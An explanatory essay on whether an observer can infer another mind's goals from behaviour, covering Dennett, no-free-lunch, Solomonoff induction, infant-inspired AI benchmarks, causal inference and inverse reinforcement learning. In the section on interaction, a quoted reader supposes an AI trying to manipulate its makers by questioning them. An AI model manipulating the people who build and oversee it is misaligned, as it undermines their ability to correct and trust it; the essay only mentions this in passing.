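Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which he developed from 1971 onwards, is a way of predicting behaviour. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want given its needs, and expect it to act accordingly. The method works on people, dogs and chess computers. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way really has beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all there is to having them.

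Dennett imagined an observer much like Yudkowsky's superintelligence, a group of Martians so good at physics that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle, without ever thinking of us as having minds. A woman answers the phone, and her side of the conversation makes it clear that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way. A human bystander predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian reaches the same prediction after an enormous calculation, and can't understand how the human did it with so little. Dennett concluded that the Martians would be missing something real, a pattern in human behaviour that is visible only to someone who takes the intentional stance.

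Dennett thought that if two interpretations predicted a creature's behaviour equally well but disagreed about its beliefs, no deeper fact would decide between them. He sided with Quine on this, against Lewis. If he was right, an observer who couldn't choose between the interpretations wouldn't be missing anything.

In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong accepts much of this, but while Dennett takes his stance to predict people, Armstrong wants to find out what they prefer so that someone can satisfy those preferences. For that purpose, a tie between two explanations is a serious problem. An observer at the fork trying to take the creature where it wants to be would go in opposite directions depending on which explanation they accepted, even if no deeper fact distinguishes the two.

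### What it is like to be the creature

There may be more to a mind than beliefs and goals. In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Thomas Nagel pointed out that bats find their way by sonar, a sense unlike any of ours. We could learn how a bat's brain works, what the bat is hunting and where it thinks the moth is, and still not know what any of this is like for the bat. Unlike Quine, Nagel thought there is a fact here, but he argued that creatures like us may be unable to form the concepts to state it. He added that Martians who tried to imagine being human would be in the same position, and would be wrong to conclude that being human isn't like anything.

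## What the observer must assume beforehand

The observer at the fork could learn what the creature wanted only because it had already assumed something about how rational the creature was. An observer of animals, planets or dice can learn about cases it hasn't seen only by assuming something about how they resemble the cases it has seen. The American physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved a precise version of this in 1996.

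### No learner without a bias

Suppose a creature will turn left or right at each of ten forks, and the observer has seen seven of the turns. The other three can go 2³ = 8 ways. If all eight are equally likely, any guess about the three will get 1.5 of them correct on average, however the observer arrived at it. Someone who has seen seven left turns and predicts three more will do no better on average than someone who predicts three right turns because the creature must be due for a change.

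Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. Take a learner L that sees some examples D and then predicts yes-or-no answers for cases outside D. Let F be the set of all functions that fit D, and average the learner's error rate over them with equal weight:

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \text{Err}(L, f, D) = \frac{1}{2}$$

The answer is one half for every L, so a learner that beats chance in some worlds must do worse than chance in others. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search methods in 1997.

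The no-free-lunch theorem gives every possible function equal weight. This is itself a strong assumption, because it makes each unseen choice independent of all the choices the observer has seen, as if the creature were tossing a coin. Of all possible sequences of 1,000 left and right turns, fewer than one in a thousand have a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself, and real creatures are far more regular than that. Micah Goldblum and colleagues made this argument in 2023. They also found that even language models with random, untrained weights tend to produce simple sequences, so their bias toward simplicity may suit the world better than the theorem's average case would suggest.

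The theorem implies that an observer succeeds when its bias fits the world, and that it can't get all of that bias from the data it is trying to interpret. It doesn't imply that learning is hopeless, or that all biases are equally good in our universe.

### Whether simplicity is enough

The obvious bias to try is a preference for simple explanations, and Solomonoff induction is its purest form. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that it predicts very well. The reason is easiest to see when the data come from a deterministic program. If the program is K bits long, it starts with about 2⁻ᴷ of the observer's total probability. At each step the observer predicts whichever bit has most of the remaining probability. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, but none of the true program's share. After m mistakes, at most 2⁻ᵐ is left, and this includes the true program's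 2⁻ᴷ, so m can't exceed K.

Solomonoff's bound extends this to sources that involve chance. Let μ be the true source of a sequence of bits, K(μ) its description length, and M the observer's prediction. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

The left side is the total expected squared error over an endless sequence. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347, so the errors must eventually shrink towards zero.

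The bound is less useful for a short video. An observer could be off by 0.1 on each of the first 34,600 bits without violating it. The discussion of the apple used illustrative figures of about a megabyte for the true description and 0.3 megabytes for the compressed video. With those figures, the bound allows a total error of about 2.8 million. An observer that gave every bit of the compressed file a probability of one half would have a total error of only 600,000, so for a file this short Solomonoff's bound doesn't guarantee even that level of accuracy.

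Description length also depends on the programming language, or in Solomonoff's terms on the reference machine. If U and V are two machines that can each run any program, then

$$K_U(\mu) \le K_V(\mu) + c$$

where c is the length of a program that makes U behave like V. This constant doesn't depend on the data, and people often dismiss it for that reason. In languages designed to make such programs short, it can be a little over 200 bits. But the three positions of the apple came to fewer than 27 bits, and a hypothesis that is 200 bits longer on one machine than on another starts out about 10⁶⁰ times less probable there. With a long enough stream of data the two observers will come to agree about what they will see next. With three frames they may simply report the preferences of their machines.

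They may never agree about the makers' goals, because the bound applies only to predictions. The two surviving explanations of the creature at the fork predict the same turns, so any initial advantage the reference machine gives one of them is permanent. A bias toward simplicity is therefore probably good enough for an observer that has a lot of data and wants forecasts, but it is not enough for one that wants to know somebody's goals.

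A poor choice of machine can do more damage once the observer acts on its beliefs. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that some machines make an agent sure that any departure from its routine will end in disaster. The agent therefore never tries one and never finds out that it was wrong.

### Where the assumptions come from

Solomonoff's observer considers every program at once, which no physical observer can do. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023) discusses how much this matters, in response to the argument over Yudkowsky's apple. It was written under a pseudonym by a computer scientist who had done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain. The author accepts, for the sake of argument, that three pictures of an apple might contain enough information to determine the theory of gravity, but doesn't believe any superintelligence would find the theory.

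The essay distinguishes between what data imply and what anyone can compute from them. If someone tells you that they have three siblings, and that the first is male and the second female, you can't infer the sex of the third, however intelligent you are. A map, by contrast, does determine the shortest route through 25 cities, but there are about 3 × 10²³ routes to compare, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need roughly ten million years. Encryption also relies on answers that the data determine but that would take too long to compute.

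The example is overstated, because finding the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities is hopeless only for someone who tries every route. In 2006 mathematicians found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip. One reader added that approximate answers are often good enough. In a way the correction supports the original argument, because those mathematicians relied on half a century of theorems about which routes they could safely ignore.

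The essay's main idea is that a mind makes inferences in steps, and each step uses what the mind already has. For example, a child first multiplies by repeated addition, then memorises a table, then uses the table to multiply long numbers, and can't learn about powers before learning to multiply. A very clever observer might seem to skip steps, but it would need prior knowledge to know which ones to skip. The essay concludes that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is a contradiction.

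The observer might simply have the right inductive bias, but the author argues that such a bias is knowledge a mind begins with, and needs an origin as much as any other knowledge does. If engineers filled a large neural network with random numbers and by absurd luck hit on exactly the values that training would have produced, the network would have learned nothing, so everything it could do would have to count as inductive bias. If a second superintelligence designed the observer, the same question arises about where that superintelligence got its knowledge.

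I think the argument is right about where bias comes from but weak about speed. Getting from knowing nothing to discovering gravity takes some minimum number of steps, but that minimum may not be large, and the author admits that nobody has defined the problem well enough to say. One reader compared this to arithmetic. There are limits to how fast anything can multiply, but he still wouldn't bet on all of human civilisation to multiply faster than a ZX81, a cheap home computer from 1981.

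The same reader brought up AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi and became stronger than any human at each. It rediscovered centuries of theory in hours or days because it had the exact rules, so it could play millions of games against itself and see who won. An observer with a video of a rock has no rules for the makers' behaviour and can't generate more of it.

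Another reader suggested that a superintelligence could keep millions of hypotheses in memory and weigh them all, whereas a human champions one. The author answered that something still has to construct those hypotheses. A third reader claimed that large neural networks already approximate Solomonoff induction, because a big network in effect searches through a huge number of smaller ones. Someone objected that a network of fixed size lacks the capacity for tasks as simple as adding one to a binary number of any length, and they didn't settle the disagreement.

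The most awkward reply for the author concerned the human genome. Newborn babies have a lot of useful bias, and a reader pointed out that their DNA holds less than 1 GB. The arithmetic is simple. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits:

$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bits} = 6.2 \times 10^9\ \text{bits} \approx 775\ \text{MB}$$

That amount of information also has to cover the rest of the body, including the liver and toenails. The author hadn't realised the figure was so low, but answered that DNA is more like the input to a very complicated process than a full description of a person. The cell's machinery and the mother's state also supply information. Another reader added nine times the original amount for the womb, and the total was still under 10 GB.

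Everything that people know from birth about other minds probably fits in a file smaller than a film. An observer could easily carry a bias of that size, but natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to find it, acting on animals that lived among other animals and died when they misread them. The three webcam frames, at 2.8 megabytes, are about 1/280 the size of the genome and contain no animals.

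### Reading minds like one's own

According to Armstrong's theorem, behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, yet people infer each other's wishes from behaviour well enough to drive in traffic. Armstrong explains this by supposing that humans share two mental mechanisms. One turns another person's behaviour into a guess about what he wants, and the other uses that guess to predict what he will do. Evolution gave everybody nearly the same mechanisms, so two people who see a man go red in the face, shout and throw a punch agree that he is angry. The man agrees too, because he interprets himself with much the same mechanisms.

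People in effect bring the assumptions that the theorem requires to every encounter. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because observers with the same bias would agree even if the bias were wrong. Successful predictions are better evidence, but Armstrong expects the machinery to work only in typical situations. It differs somewhat between cultures, and he thinks it would start to fail on people who had rewritten their own minds, or on an AI. Programmers can't easily copy it into a machine either, because people can use it without knowing how it works.

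Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) gives an evolutionary reason why human minds are alike. Suppose a piece of mental machinery needs ten genes working together, and half of the population has each gene. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so the machinery would rarely be useful. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone has the genes for it. People differ in the details but share the same basic design, so our ancestors could predict each other by asking what they would do themselves.

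Observers who assume that another species thinks as they do will misjudge a mind that is built differently. Yudkowsky's example is the old science-fiction magazine cover on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman. The artist finds the woman attractive and treats that as a fact about her, without considering whether an insect from another planet would find her attractive. People who make this mistake don't notice that they have made an inference they could check, because it seems to them to be part of what they see.

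*Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008) describes a more serious case. Some biologists before the 1960s expected animals to limit their breeding when food was short, for the good of the group. Michael Wade later tested selection between groups in the laboratory by breeding from the groups of flour beetles with the smallest populations. The beetles evolved to eat their neighbours' eggs and larvae. This does keep numbers down, but a person looking for a way to do that would have ruled it out before consciously considering it.

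A human's built-in model of other humans strongly biases how they interpret another species and may mislead them. An alien observing humans would have the same trouble with its own model. Without any such model, the observer could only favor the simplest explanation, which can't separate goals from mistakes. A less drastic approach is to keep a few general assumptions, such as that agents pursue things and avoid wasted effort, and infer the rest from the data. Researchers have tried this with machines.

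### Machines that watch shapes move

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts experiments on babies into a test for AI. Each episode begins with eight short videos in which a simple shape, the agent, moves around a grid seen from above. A ninth video then either fits the earlier ones or doesn't. Babies tend to look longer at what they didn't expect. A machine passes if its predictions are further off for the unexpected video than for the expected one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The machine can't act or request more data, so this is a test of passive observation.

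In one task, eight videos show an agent going to the same one of two objects, always in roughly the same place, and the objects then swap places. The agent might like the object or the spot where it stood, and the videos fit both explanations. This is a small-scale version of the no-free-lunch problem, and babies solve it with a bias towards objects. In an experiment by Amanda Woodward, babies of five and nine months expected a hand to reach for the same toy in its new position.

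Gandhi and colleagues trained three neural networks on 80 per cent of 28,000 practice episodes. None learned to predict that an agent would go to its preferred object. One scored 26.3 per cent, well below chance, because it predicted as though the agent preferred the location, even though the practice episodes contained evidence against this. The other two scored 48.3 and 47.6 per cent and mostly predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object.

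A year later, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues wrote the missing assumptions into a program in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022). They assumed that an agent's goals are objects, that it prefers some objects to others, and that it moves more or less efficiently. The program uses the eight videos only to estimate which object the agent prefers and how efficiently it moves. For each task, the table compares the percentage of pairs the program got right with that of the best of the three networks.

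| What the observer has to expect | Best network | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps its preferred object | 48.3 | 99.7 |
| Different agents have their own preferences | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| An agent settles for less if its favourite is out of reach | 81.6 | 99.7 |
| An agent fetches a key only when something blocks the way | 79.9 | 98.5 |
| An agent takes an efficient route | 88.8 | 96.0 |

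A calculation shows why eight videos can be enough. Suppose the model starts by treating every possible strength of preference for either of two objects as equally likely. After the agent goes to the blue object eight times, the model assigns a probability of (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90 per cent, to the agent choosing blue on the next trip.

These scores show the value of the right bias, but not how an observer could acquire it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues knew which expectations the test would check. They also gave their program the positions of the walls, objects and agents directly, so it never had to find an agent in a picture. The benchmark counts an answer as right if it matches the expectations of human infants. For a species that cared about places rather than objects, the network that scored 26.3 per cent would have had the better theory.

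Stojnic and several of the same colleagues later ran the tests on 11-month-old babies. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) reports that the babies expected agents to go for objects rather than locations, while AI models often expected the reverse. It adds that in work from 2024, neural networks were still limited at attributing goals.

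Newer networks have made progress on a related problem, predicting where an agent is heading from its route so far. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports a network that picks the right destination 36 per cent of the time from half of the route and 56 per cent from all of it. Using a prior over destinations alone gets 12 per cent. The network did almost equally well on agents that were not in its training data. But its training used labels for the agents' mental states, which no passive observer of an unknown species would have. A Bayesian method given an exact model of how the agents moved still did better.

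### Predicting orbits without Newton

An observer with enough data might not need the right assumptions if predicting accurately forced it to discover how the world works. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by simulating ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and training a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

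They then tested whether the network had learned anything like gravity. After further training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. In a separate test, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems, then used a second program to find the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where the m's are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. In one sample, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law all five times.

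A related experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn what their task requires. A network that had learned to predict legal moves often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board still allowed the correct set of legal moves. An observer trained to predict a creature's next step might likewise lump together quite different states of mind that lead to the same step.

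Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models from mid-2025, which had surely been trained on text about Newton. Each model was given a planet's path and ten of the forces, without being told that they were forces, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor, but the trial covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied directly to this result in *From Kepler to Newton*. They attributed it to the network's biases and found that three small changes fixed the problem. Vafa's group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network an unrelated random code for each, so it had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. They also added a little noise to the past positions in training, so that small errors wouldn't build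 up. With these two changes the network learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had done in the seventeenth century, but it still didn't rely on forces.

The last change was to let the network see only the two most recent positions. The reason this works is the second difference from the apple video. For a short time step Δt,

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} + \vec a_i\,(\Delta t)^2$$

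where the r's are positions and a is the acceleration that gravity causes. Two points aren't enough to draw an ellipse, so a network that sees only two has little choice but to work out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues could then read the force from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.999. When the network saw 100 past positions, this fell to about 0.9, while the measurements of the ellipse came out at 0.998.

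The reply shows that the failure wasn't a limit of transformers and that a fairly general bias can be enough, but I don't think this helps an observer who doesn't already know the answer. Liu and colleagues knew that Newton's laws need only two positions, and they knew to look for a force. The network that saw 100 positions also predicted better than the one that had found Newton's forces, so an observer that judged its theories by their predictions in this experiment would have kept the ellipses. People know which restriction leads to the mechanism for planets, but nobody knows the corresponding restriction for an unfamiliar mind.

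### Whether different minds reach the same concepts

An observer would need fewer assumptions if all intelligent minds ended up with the same concepts, because it could use its own concepts as a first guess about another mind's. Minsky argued for this in 1985, partly on the basis of an experiment. He and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the first few thousand Turing machines, the simplest possible computers, in order of size. Most stopped, erased their data or got stuck in a loop. The few that did something interesting all did the same kind of counting.

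Minsky concluded that no other idea nearly as simple as arithmetic does a similar job, so any mind that searches through simple ideas will find arithmetic itself rather than something close to it. He thought the same was true of some ideas about causes, goals and the use of scarce resources. The argument has the same weakness as Solomonoff's reference machine, because which ideas count as simple depends on the notation, although a mind would probably find counting early in most notations. Even if Minsky was right, an observer would learn only that the target species has a concept of a goal, not what its members' goals are.

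The philosopher Nicholas Rescher denied the conclusion in an essay of the same year, *Extraterrestrial Science*, arguing that sharing a universe with aliens does not mean we must share a science with them. He thought science comes from the interaction between nature and the inquirer, so creatures with other senses and needs would ask other questions. A species that lived under permanent cloud might understand fluids thoroughly and have no astronomy. Rescher still allowed that aliens could count. He and Minsky, neither of whom had evidence from actual aliens, disagree mainly about how far a shared core extends.

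Researchers can test this in a limited way by comparing what different neural networks have learned. Rishi Jha and colleagues did so in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a model uses to represent a piece of text. Within a model, texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models will represent the same sentence with completely different numbers, so researchers usually translate between them by giving both models the same sentences and comparing the embeddings.

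Jha and colleagues translated between two models' embeddings without any matching sentences. They took a set of embeddings from each model, made from different texts, and trained a translator to meet two conditions. A second network, trained to spot fakes, had to be unable to tell the translator's output from the second model's real embeddings, and translating an embedding there and back had to return the original. For some pairs of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct embeddings, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. This could work only because the two sets had nearly the same shape.

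The result is striking because the translator learned to translate from records alone, which Quine's linguist couldn't do. But every model in the study was trained on human data. Most had similar designs and were trained on text from the same web, and the two piles came from the same kind of writing. The method worked less well with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. The result is good evidence that similar learners organise the same human material in similar ways. It is much weaker evidence about a species that has never read human writing, and an observer with only a video of that species would have no embeddings to compare.

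The method also needs the shape to be lopsided. If swapping everything a species wants for everything it avoids left all the distances unchanged, two translations would fit equally well, and one of them would be backwards. People use pleasant words more often than unpleasant ones, which helps distinguish the two translations for human languages. An observer would have to assume that another species does the same.

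## What interaction adds

An observer that could offer a member of the species two things and watch which it took would have less need to assume which are the species' likes and which are its dislikes. Readers of *That Alien Message* thought that watching would have to lead to some interaction of this kind. One wrote that an AI hoping to manipulate its makers would have to "actually ask them questions". Another made a similar point about physics: "You need to DROP a rock, and compare it to an undropped rock." This reader doubted that a single picture could show how anything would behave if something about it changed.

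An observer that can interact with another mind can ask the questions whose answers it is least able to predict, and can separate causes that always occur together in what it observes. If the other mind is willing, it can also choose answers that are useful to the observer.

### Choosing the questions

Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2²⁰ hypotheses, a little over a million, if each question splits the remaining probability in half. An observer that only watches cannot choose what it sees, and most of what an animal does is predictable. If the observer could have predicted each observation with 99 per cent confidence, each one gives it about 0.08 bits on average, and it needs about 250 of them to match the twenty questions. At 99.9 per cent confidence, it needs about 1,750.

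One reader of the story calculated how such differences add up by comparing an observer that eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses each day with one that eliminates a quarter. The reader said that narrowing a billion hypotheses to one would take the first observer 20 days and the second 49, but those figures are for a million hypotheses. A billion would take 30 and 73 days. In both cases, the slower observer takes about 2.4 times as long.

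The gap can be much larger than that. Suppose a creature eats any fruit above a certain sweetness and leaves the rest, and the observer wants to know where the limit lies on a scale from 0 to 1. An observer that hands over the fruit starts at the midpoint and halves the uncertain range with every offer. If it can only watch the creature come across fruit at random, the limit lies somewhere between the sweetest fruit the creature has refused and the least sweet it has eaten. After N fruits, the average width of the uncertain range is roughly

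$$\text{choosing: } 2^{-N} \qquad\qquad \text{watching: } \frac{2}{N}$$

Ten offers narrow the limit to about a thousandth of the scale. Watching takes about 2,000 fruits to do the same.

Creatures make mistakes, so the observer has to ask more questions. If this one gives the wrong response one time in ten, each answer provides at most 0.53 bits of information, and separating a million hypotheses takes at least 38 questions instead of 20. The observer also has to suspect that sweetness matters before asking about it. Questions can separate only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of, so Lem's scientists might have done little better with a transmitter.

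Some of this benefit is available without touching anything. Astronomers can't move a star, but they can decide which one to look at next.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Even with good questions, an observer can't tell which of two possible causes is responsible if they always occur together. Suppose a lamp outside a creature's burrow is lit half the time. The creature is out 90 per cent of the time when the lamp is lit and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. The light may draw the creature out, or the creature may come out because it is night, which is also when a timer turns the lamp on. If a camera films the burrow but not the sky, both explanations predict the same footage, however long it runs.

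An observer that can switch the lamp on needs only a few days to tell whether the lamp or darkness attracts the creature. It lights the lamp at random hours. If the lamp attracts the creature, the creature will be out for about 90 per cent of the hours when the lamp is lit. If darkness attracts it, it will be out for about 50 per cent of them, because half of those hours fall in daylight.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which he associates with seeing, doing and imagining. At the level of seeing, an observer asks how often the creature is out when the lamp is lit, or P(out | lit). At the level of doing, the observer asks how often the creature would be out if somebody lit the lamp, which Pearl writes as P(out | do(lit)). At the level of imagining, the observer asks about a particular case, such as whether a creature that came out tonight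 with the lamp lit would have stayed in if the lamp had been off.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe all three levels with one kind of model. Every variable in the model gets its value from an equation,

$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(\text{pa}_i, u_i)$$

where pa stands for the variable's direct causes and u for background factors outside the model. Running the equations produces what an observer sees. To represent an intervention, you replace one equation with a fixed value, such as "lit", and leave the others alone. To imagine how tonight might have gone, you do the same thing but keep tonight's background factors.

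Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level almost never settle questions at the level above. For almost every model, some other model produces exactly the same observations but gives different results when someone intervenes. "Almost every" is meant mathematically, so the exceptions have measure zero, just as a single point on a dartboard has zero area. They note that no amount of computation or data closes the gap. This bears directly on Yudkowsky's superintelligence, whose advantage over us is that it can think much harder about the same film.

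According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), observed frequencies never determine the results of all possible interventions without further assumptions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends this theorem to coarser descriptions, so describing the creature in terms of wants and habits instead of nerve cells doesn't help. A complete record of one individual's life isn't enough either. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) points out that two models can agree on one individual's entire history and disagree about what an intervention would do.

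These theorems establish that something is missing but not how much. Emadi (2026) measured the missing part in bits in *The Causal Description Gap*. The construction can be pictured as a herd of ten deer, in which one leads and each of the others copies one particular deer. After an alarm, the leader runs half the time, and the whole herd runs or stays put with it.

There are n^(n−1) ways to arrange who copies whom among n deer, which for ten deer is exactly a billion. Every arrangement produces the same two pictures, ten deer running or ten deer standing. An observer that sees only those pictures lacks about 30 bits of information about the herd, and seeing more of them doesn't help. If the observer can hold one deer still during an alarm, that deer's followers stay too, and so do their followers, while the rest may still run. Doing this to each deer in turn reveals the whole arrangement.

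A preference for simple explanations is a poor substitute for those experiments. It favours tidy arrangements, such as nine deer that all copy the leader. But there are only about a million programs shorter than 20 bits, so at most about one arrangement in a thousand has a description that short, and the pictures give no evidence that the real herd's arrangement is among them.

The shortfall grows quickly with the size of the herd. In a herd with one leader, ten lieutenants that copy it, and ten followers, each follower may or may not be watching each lieutenant, which makes 100 unknown links. A follower runs only if the leader and every lieutenant it watches are running. Emadi shows that if every pattern of links is equally likely, a passive observer has at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of getting them all right, however long it watches. Ten experiments, each holding a different lieutenant still,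 are enough to identify every link, and in the worst case at least ten are needed.

Even experiments don't settle every question at the level of imagining. Suppose that creatures at a fork turn left half the time, and still do when a buzzer sounds. The buzzer may have no effect, or it may reverse every creature's choice. Testing more creatures can't show which is true, because nobody can run the same creature through the same moment twice. In one of Emadi's constructions, an observer that knows the result of every possible experiment of this kind still lacks about one bit for every two variables. The question of why a particular creature did something on a particular evening is also at this level.

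### When watching is enough

All of these results allow for exceptions when the observer can assume something about how the causes are arranged. Real deer also make mistakes, which can help an observer in much the same way as an experimenter holding a deer back. Suppose that each deer occasionally fails to notice the one it copies, independently of all the others. When a deer misses an alarm, its followers usually stay put as well, so each deer agrees most often with the ones directly linked to it. Given enough pictures, an observer could work out all the links. It still couldn't tell which way the copying runs, because any of the ten deer could be the leader, but it would lack only about 3.3 bits of information instead of 30.

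That argument fails if something hidden, such as a smell on the wind, affects several deer at once. Emadi finds the same pattern in general. If the background factors are independent of each other and every combination of values sometimes occurs, an observer that has the causal diagram, which shows which variables influence which, lacks only a small, fixed number of bits, however large the system. With hidden common causes, the shortfall can grow with the size of the system even if the observer has the whole diagram.

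The lamp works in a similar way. Suppose the camera can now see the sky, the bulb fails on some nights, and the timer sometimes leaves the lamp burning by day. The observer can then work out the effect of lighting the lamp without ever touching the switch:

$$P(\text{out} \mid do(\text{lit})) = \sum_{t} P(\text{out} \mid \text{lit}, t)\,P(t)$$

Here t is either night or day. The formula compares nights with nights and days with days, then averages the results. It is correct only if nothing else affects both the lamp and the creature. If storms cut the power and also keep the creature indoors, the observer will overestimate the lamp's effect. Pearl's do-calculus provides rules for determining, from a diagram of what influences what, when a conversion like this one is valid.

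The commenter who wanted to compare a dropped rock with an undropped one asked for slightly more than an observer needs. Astronomers couldn't experiment on planets, but they learned how gravity weakens with distance by watching planets at many distances from the sun and assuming that one law governed them all. Three frames of one falling rock lack that variety, but a species whose members live in many different circumstances might provide it.

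### A third path at the fork

The creature that always turned left towards A might want A, or it might want B and act against its own goals. Suppose the observer now clears a third path, which leads to C.

A rational creature that wants A still takes the path to A with probability 0.9, and each of the others with probability 0.05. A creature that wants B and acts against its goals avoids B, but it has no reason to prefer A to C. It takes each of those with probability 0.475. If the creature chooses A ten times in a row, the likelihood ratio is

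$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.475}\right)^{10} \approx 596$$

An observer that began 80 per cent sure that the creature was rational started with odds of 4 to 1 between these two explanations. The odds are now about 2,400 to 1. More turns at the old fork, however many, would have left them at 4 to 1. A storm that cleared the same path would have been just as informative, but the observer might have waited years for one.

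One explanation remains that no experiment could rule out. The creature may hate A, not care about B or C, and always go for whatever it hates most. It would then take the path to A with probability 0.9, just like a creature that loves A. When there were only two paths, wanting B and hating A amounted to the same thing. The third path distinguishes them, but it rules out only a self-defeating creature that wants B.

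More paths won't help, because this is the reversed pair that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The lover of A and the self-defeating hater of A will respond identically to every path, gift and threat, so the observer's odds between them will stay the same as in the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this ambiguity worse than the better-known ones in inferring goals, because watching the creature perform more tasks doesn't necessarily remove it. Evolution doesn't obviously remove it either, since an animal that hated food and ate it for that reason would be as well fed as one that liked it.

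### Moving the walls

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually rule out the reversed creature by assuming that their subject is rational in some specific sense. With that assumption, they can learn a great deal from experiments.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and pass through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. An experimenter can find out which is true by moving the walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which begins to show how much it values y.

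They then ask how few experiments would be enough for someone who could rearrange the maze in any way at all, even so that a single step leads from one corner to the opposite one. In each experiment, the experimenter sees what the agent would do on every square. The method has two stages:

- Pair off the squares and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. The winners go on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until only the agent's favourite square is left. A second tournament finds the square it likes least.
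- On every other square, let the agent either stay where it is or accept a gamble that sends it to its favourite square or its least favourite one. Changing the odds until the agent is indifferent shows where the square lies between the two extremes.

Each round of a tournament halves the number of candidates, and each change of odds halves the uncertainty about every square at once. For 100 squares and an accuracy of one per cent, this takes about 21 experiments. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of squares and ε is the error the experimenter will accept.

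Real experimenters can't send a mouse wherever they like, so Amin and Singh also tested a version in which they could only add and remove walls. In their simulated 10-by-10 mazes, one square was worth 10 points to the agent, five were worth 1 point each, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, their best estimate was off by more than 5 points for at least one square. After 25 random mazes, the largest error fell to about 0.97 points. When a program instead picked each maze from only ten random candidates, choosing the one that ruled out the most sets of goals, the largest error reached that level after 16 mazes and fell to 0.27 after 25.

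All of this depends on an agent that makes the best possible choice in every maze, and even then some things stay unknown. Square values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units differ. An agent that cares about nothing could also do anything, including what an agent with strong preferences would do. Amin and Singh don't require their method to recognise such an agent.

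Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a less perfect agent. It sometimes picks worse actions, but the worse an action is, the less often it picks it, according to the same exponential rule that Baker and colleagues used for aliens in a maze. They show exactly what a single environment leaves open. Let π(a | s) be how often the agent takes action a in place s. Choose any function v you like for how well the agent expects to do from each place onwards. Then the reward

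$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')$$

explains the agent's behaviour perfectly. Here λ measures how random its choices are, γ how much it cares about the future, and T how likely each action is to lead to each next place. The trouble is that an animal may go to a place because it likes the place or because it likes where the place leads, and the frequency of its visits mixes the two together.

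An environment with ten places and four actions in each has 40 unknown rewards. The agent's behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the frequencies of the four actions in each place must add up to one. That leaves ten free numbers, the values of v at each place. If an observer moves the same agent to an environment where its actions lead to different places, there are ten more unknown values of v, but the rewards must be the same in both environments. This gives 40 equations with 20 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine every reward up to a constant that has no effect on behaviour.

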